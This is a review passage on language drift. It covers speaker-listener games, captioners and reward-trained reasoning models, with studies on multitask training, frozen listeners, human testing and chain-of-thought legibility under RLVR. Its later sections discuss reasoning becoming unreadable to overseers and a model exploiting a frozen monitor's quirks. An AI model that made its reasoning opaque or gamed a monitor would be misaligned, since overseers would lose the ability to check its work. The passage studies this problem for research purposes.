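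Jacob and colleagues reduced the drift with multitask training, in which several speakers share one listener and each speaker plays under different rules. This differs from the multi-task training of the captioner, which combines reward with captions. The idea comes from the two-button game. If its speaker and listener follow English usage with probabilities $x$ and $y$, training on reward changes these at the rates

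$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - \frac{1}{2}$$

Adding the two equations shows that $x + y - 1$ grows at a rate proportional to its size, and subtracting them shows that the difference between $x$ and $y$ shrinks. So a pair that starts with $x + y$ below 1 settles on the swapped code.

Now add a second speaker for a task in which the buttons are reversed, so that the triangle calls for blue. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the probabilities that the two speakers send "push red" for the triangle. In English, $x_1$ should be 1 and $x_2$ should be 0. Up to a constant factor, the rates are

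$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = y - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -\left(y - \frac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x_1 - x_2$$

If both speakers start with the same habits, their influences on the listener cancel at first. As long as the listener follows English more than half the time, $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ falls, and the growing difference between them pushes the listener further towards English. When two speakers that start at 30% share the listener that starts at 60%, the listener ends up with English instead of the swapped code. The proof requires the speakers to start identical and the listener to start above one half.

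In the strategy game, training under three sets of rules lowered the drift score from 2.98 to 1.98. Jacob and colleagues also paired the listeners with an unfamiliar speaker that had been trained only to imitate human instructions. The table shows the share of games won under the original rules.

| Listener's training | Games in total | With its own speaker | With the unfamiliar speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
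| One set of rules | 15,000 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One set of rules | 45,000 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three sets of rules | 45,000 | 76.5% | 60.7% |

After 45,000 games, the listener with one set of rules scored ten points higher than the multitask listener when each played with its own speaker, but slightly lower when both played with the unfamiliar one. Changing speakers lowered the single-rule-set listener's score by 28 points. Not all of that drop is due to drift, since the unfamiliar speaker had never trained to win and probably gave weaker orders, but the multitask listener lost only 16 points with the same speaker.

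### Choosing listeners for a test

A speaker should be tested with listeners that took no part in its training. A new model can expose a code that depends on one particular partner, as it did for Wang and colleagues. Sullivan and Koller similarly measure drift in reasoning models by how well an outside model can follow the written reasoning. Some of the listeners should be people, because models can share habits that people lack.

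In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained speakers to describe a marked object in a photograph so that a model listener could point to it. One version of the training rewarded only the words up to the listener's first correct guess, and the speaker's descriptions shrank to about two words. The speaker's success rate stayed at 46% with a model listener that had played no part in the training, but fell from 75% to 67% with people. Testing with the unfamiliar model alone would have missed this drop.

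A second copy of the same model is an even weaker test. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players described abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds. By the last ten rounds, pairs of GPT-5 models were right 99% of the time and pairs of people 93%, but a person paired with GPT-5 was right only about 70% of the time. These models had no reward training on the game, so two copies can succeed almost every time with each other and still do much worse with people, even without drift caused by reward.

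Tests with people can also show that a learned code is harmless. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker in simulated games to prefer the shortest description that a model listener understood. The speaker was given no human examples of how to shorten its descriptions. When it repeatedly described the same photographs to people, its messages became 41% shorter over the game while people's success rose.

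## Later evidence, from captioners to reasoning models

No one seems to have published a replication of the 2020 reranking experiment, although there could be one among the papers that cite it. Several groups have reproduced language drift in other games, so the problem is well established. But the evidence that people understand a reranking speaker better than a fine-tuned one still comes from one set of experiments with clip art.

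A year later, Gupta and colleagues, including Lazaridou, compared several ways of training speakers and tested the speakers with people. They described the reranker but left it out of the comparison. Liu and colleagues trained the most similar speaker, which had an internal listener. A separate model listener picked the right picture 83% of the time when the speaker did not use the internal listener's scores, and 88% when it relied on them almost entirely. The sentences also became more fluent. This supports reranking as a way to win the game, but the judge was a model, and the speaker was also learning from human captions throughout.

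### Whether the captioner has to stay frozen

Freezing a captioner prevents drift but also keeps it from improving. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) measured this tradeoff in Lee, Cho and Kiela's translation game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. With the French–English model frozen, training the English–German model raised German BLEU by 5.3 points. Training both models freely raised it by 11.3 points, but English BLEU fell by 10.2.

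Freezing therefore achieved a little under half of the free pair's gain, compared with about three quarters in the original experiment. The training method may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used a single reward for each message, whereas Lu and colleagues passed an error signal back through the English–German model to each English word.

Their own remedy, seeded iterated learning, raised German BLEU by 12.6 points with no loss of English. Each round starts with a copy of the French–English model. The copy, called the teacher, trains on the task together with the German model for a limited number of steps, and then translates a batch of French sentences. The original model, called the student, learns to imitate these translations, again for a limited number of steps, so reward never changes it directly. The German model then adapts to the student, and the next round begins.

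Lu and colleagues argue that a student with little time to learn picks up the teacher's regular habits but misses many of its odd ones. In most rounds, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the rounds early and continued with ordinary training on the task, the English deteriorated quickly.

They also tried mixing the task with human translations, as in the multi-task training of 2020. With a small weight on the human examples, the English drifted. The largest weight they tried prevented this, but German BLEU was 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

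These results show that a speaker can keep learning without losing its English, at least by automatic measures. The frozen model had no reranker, so the results don't measure how well reranking would have worked. Choosing among the model's sampled translations might have recovered some of the missing gain.

Drift also depends on which parts of a speaker are frozen. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) froze an image encoder and a language model and used reward to train only the adapter, a small network between them. The speaker earned a reward when one frozen listener found the target and another did not. When the second listener saw the pictures in greyscale, the description "the yellow jacket with a black hood" shrank to "yellow". The language model's weights did not change, but the adapter changed which sentences the model was likely to write for a given picture,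 so the $\ln 20$ limit on a reranker's drift does not cover this speaker. Singh and colleagues found little drift overall, although the language degraded in some runs, and they did not test the speaker with people.

### A fine-tuned captioner that helped people

In the 2020 experiments, reward made the fine-tuned captioner harder for people to understand. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*. Their captioner was built on GPT-2 and had been trained on web images and their alt text, the descriptions that websites attach to images. The listener was a frozen copy of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million examples to match pictures with text. The captioner saw only the target and had to describe it well enough for CLIP to find it among 100 images. Fine-tuning used no human captions, and the learning rate,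 which sets the size of each update, was only $10^{-7}$.

Dessì and colleagues then asked people to find the target among ten similar pictures.

| Caption | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captioner before reward training | 36.2% |
| Human alt text | 42.8% |
| Captioner after reward training | 47.6% |

There were 500 sets of pictures for each kind of caption, so the standard error of a difference is about three points. The gain of 11.4 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over the human captions could be. The human captions were also a weak standard. One read "digital art selected for the #", while the fine-tuned captioner described the same picture as "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

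The captioner's BLEU score against the alt text fell from 7.3 to 3.9, so by that measure it had drifted. Its score against COCO, a collection of captions that people wrote specifically to describe pictures, rose from 8.5 to 14.0. Reward had moved its captions away from the style of alt text and towards plain description. A penalty for departing from the original captioner would have discouraged this improvement along with any harmful drift.

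The frozen listener probably does not fully explain why the results differed from those in 2020. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained their fine-tuned speaker with a fixed listener and a KL penalty, people were right 75% of the time, below the captioner's 78%. CLIP had learned from far more varied language than that listener, and the updates in 2023 were very small. The alt-text captioner also had more room to improve. Dessì and colleagues did not test these differences separately with people, so it is unclear which mattered most.

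### When both players learn

Joint training does not always produce a private code. Dutta and Dukkipati (2025), in *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*, found that the outcome depends heavily on the listener and the game. Their speaker combined a pretrained image network with GPT-2 and first learned basic captioning from 8,000 images. In the main version, the listener used Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, and had to find the target among 1,250 images. The researchers scored the speaker's messages against human captions.

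| Listener's language model | Images to choose from | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1,250 | 31.2 |
| Phi-2 | 400 | 23.9 |
| Phi-2 | 150 | 15.0 |
| Phi-2 | 50 | 9.1 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 3.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 1,250 | 0.6 |

With few images, the speaker learned to name only colours, because a colour was often enough to identify the target. Such a message can be true and easy to understand, so the low BLEU scores partly reflect missing detail. A larger set of images forced the speaker to describe more.

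With GPT-2-medium, which has 355 million parameters, using more images did not stop the messages from becoming gibberish. The listener still placed the target among its ten best guesses in 80% of games, compared with less than 1% by chance. Dutta and Dukkipati concluded that the two models had found a private strategy. Perhaps the larger language model interpreted English well enough from the start for English to be the easiest code to settle on. But Dutta and Dukkipati compared only two listener models, which differ in more than size, and used no human listeners.

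### Why reward for answers leaves the reasoning free

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the chain of thought and $y$ the correct answer. The expected reward on the question is the total probability of reaching $y$:

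$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x,z)$$

The sum runs over every possible chain of thought, and a readable chain counts the same as an unreadable one if both are equally likely to lead to the right answer. The reward in the two-button game also didn't favor readable language, since it depended on the button and not on the words.

Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the KL divergence

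$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi)$$

averaged over questions, where $P$ is the distribution of chains of thought and answers that people would write and $\pi$ is the model's distribution. To prove that RLVR allows unlimited drift, they imagine a policy that always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. They then mix this policy with the starting model in growing proportions. The expected reward never falls, but the probability of every other chain of thought approaches zero, and the divergence grows without limit.

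Supervised training on written solutions also scores the words of the chain of thought. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training keeps drift below a finite limit, as long as the model's fit to its training data never gets worse than it was at the start. The limit can be large if the solutions are unlike ordinary human writing.

The first proof shows what the reward permits. It counts any sequence of models with non-decreasing reward as a training run, including sequences with jumps that no real training method would make. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesize that drift appears when a task is new to the model, so that training has to discover new behaviour instead of making existing behaviour more frequent.

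### Legibility in small reasoning models

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, on written solutions, using five random seeds for each method. They then cut every chain of thought at ten points, from its start to 90% of its length. They gave each fragment, without the question, to three other small models, which predicted the original model's final answer. A prediction that matched this answer counted as a sign of legibility, even if the answer was wrong.

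The last two columns of the table compare versions with similar accuracy. They give the area under the curve of RLVR legibility minus supervised legibility, so a negative number means the RLVR text was harder to follow.

| Model | Best accuracy, RLVR | Best accuracy, supervised | Legibility gap, outside readers | Legibility gap, same model from other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
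| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Before training, Qwen's first answer was already right on 41% of the problems, but it often carried on, invented further questions and ended on a different answer. About two thirds of its gain under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started with almost no such ability, and they were the two models that became less legible than their supervised counterparts. Their RLVR versions were also harder for one another to read, which suggests that each run produced its own habits. Similarly, the codes in Wang and colleagues' game worked with one listener but failed with a new one.

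In two examples, the models misdescribe a quantity but still reach the correct answer. In a Llama example, grooming a dog costs $100 before a 30% discount. The RLVR model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", although the problem gives no price for the dog, and then correctly calculated $70 for the grooming. In a Gemma example, Amy has made 20 more friends than Lily, who has made 50. The model credited Lily with 100 friends and added 20 to get the correct total of 120.

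Such drift is hard to separate from ordinary mistakes in models this weak. A supervised Gemma model also wrote "10 - 15 = 5 cars". The legibility test is similarly hard to interpret, because a reader who sees the first 80% may be unable to guess the answer if the decisive step comes in the last sentence, however clear the writing is. The comparison is also with supervised versions rather than the models before training, so it does not show how far RLVR itself moved them.

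The 30 training runs give only limited support to the novelty hypothesis, because only one of the three models mainly sharpened an existing skill, and it also differed from the others in family and size. Sullivan and Koller used only small models as readers and did not ask people to read the text. The trained models were also small, and their text did not become as illegible as that of some larger models. For example, a GPT-5 chain of thought that the evaluation organisation METR uncovered contains fragments such as "Ear illusions."

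The models' answers did depend on the reasoning they wrote. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem, the probability of the original answer fell in every group of runs. Someone who skipped the text would therefore miss something, which matters if people are to oversee a model by reading its reasoning.

### Does limiting drift limit reward?

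In their third theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers must accept more drift to keep improving models with RLVR.

The theorem is correct for their measure, but the measure covers answers as well as language. Suppose that people and a model always write the same chain of thought in perfect English, and that only one wrong answer is possible. People give it 10% of the time and the model gives it with probability $e$. The drift score is then

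$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{1-e} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{e}$$

The score rises as the model makes fewer errors, even if the wording of its reasoning stays the same. The score is zero if the model is wrong as often as people, 0.14 nats if it is wrong once in a hundred times, and 1.06 nats if it is wrong once in a million times. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23 nats, so the score has no upper limit.

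The example also shows that the theorem implies little about how many correct answers a limit on drift would sacrifice. A limit of 1.06 nats would sacrifice at most one in a million. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not established how quickly reward rises as the limit loosens, and that a little drift may be enough for some tasks. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

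They also concede that changes in the answers alone can produce the result, but argue that this is still language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that reasoned like people but answered correctly would often write a faulty argument and then the right answer. The words of that argument would have to mean something different to the model. This is a fair point about a model that keeps writing faulty arguments, but a model could also learn to write the sound arguments that people write less often.

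The theorem depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose people solve a problem 10% of the time, and a model writes only their successful solutions, in the same proportions as they do. Under Sullivan and Koller's measure its drift is infinite, because it never writes the failed attempts. With the order reversed, as in the KL penalty of Havrylov and Titov and the $\ln 20$ limit for a reranker, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. The model's answers are all correct, so it gets the highest possible reward with a finite amount of drift, and the theorem no longer holds for every limit.

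*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides some practical evidence of a trade-off. Guo and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. A language-consistency reward, which favours keeping to one language, improved readability but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller regard this as consistent with their theorem, though they note that bilingual people also switch languages, so the mixing may not be drift in their sense. The reward also restricts which language the model uses, not what the words mean. The result concerns only one particular constraint, and in the translation game Lu and colleagues' method preserved the English while producing better German than free training did.

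### A model that reads its own messages

A reasoning model uses one set of weights both to write its chain of thought and to read it when producing the answer, whereas the speaker and joint listener of 2020 were separate. A single update can therefore change both how the model uses a phrase and how it interprets that phrase. In this respect the model resembles a speaker with a joint listener, and it loses no reward for giving a phrase a private meaning as long as the answer is right.

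The resemblance is incomplete, because no second agent earns a reward for understanding a reasoning model's chain of thought. The 2020 listener also needed the message to learn which picture was the target. A reasoning model still has the question available when it answers, so it may need its chain of thought for only part of the work. The text can then leave out steps that a person would need to follow it, even if every word keeps its ordinary meaning.

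Using a fixed listener does not carry over directly to reasoning models either. The same network reads and writes the chain of thought, so freezing it as a reader would also freeze it as a writer. A closer equivalent would be to have a separate frozen model try to reach the answer from the chain of thought, and to base part of the reward on whether it succeeds. The reasoning model could then learn to exploit the frozen model's quirks, as speakers did with fixed listeners in the earlier games.
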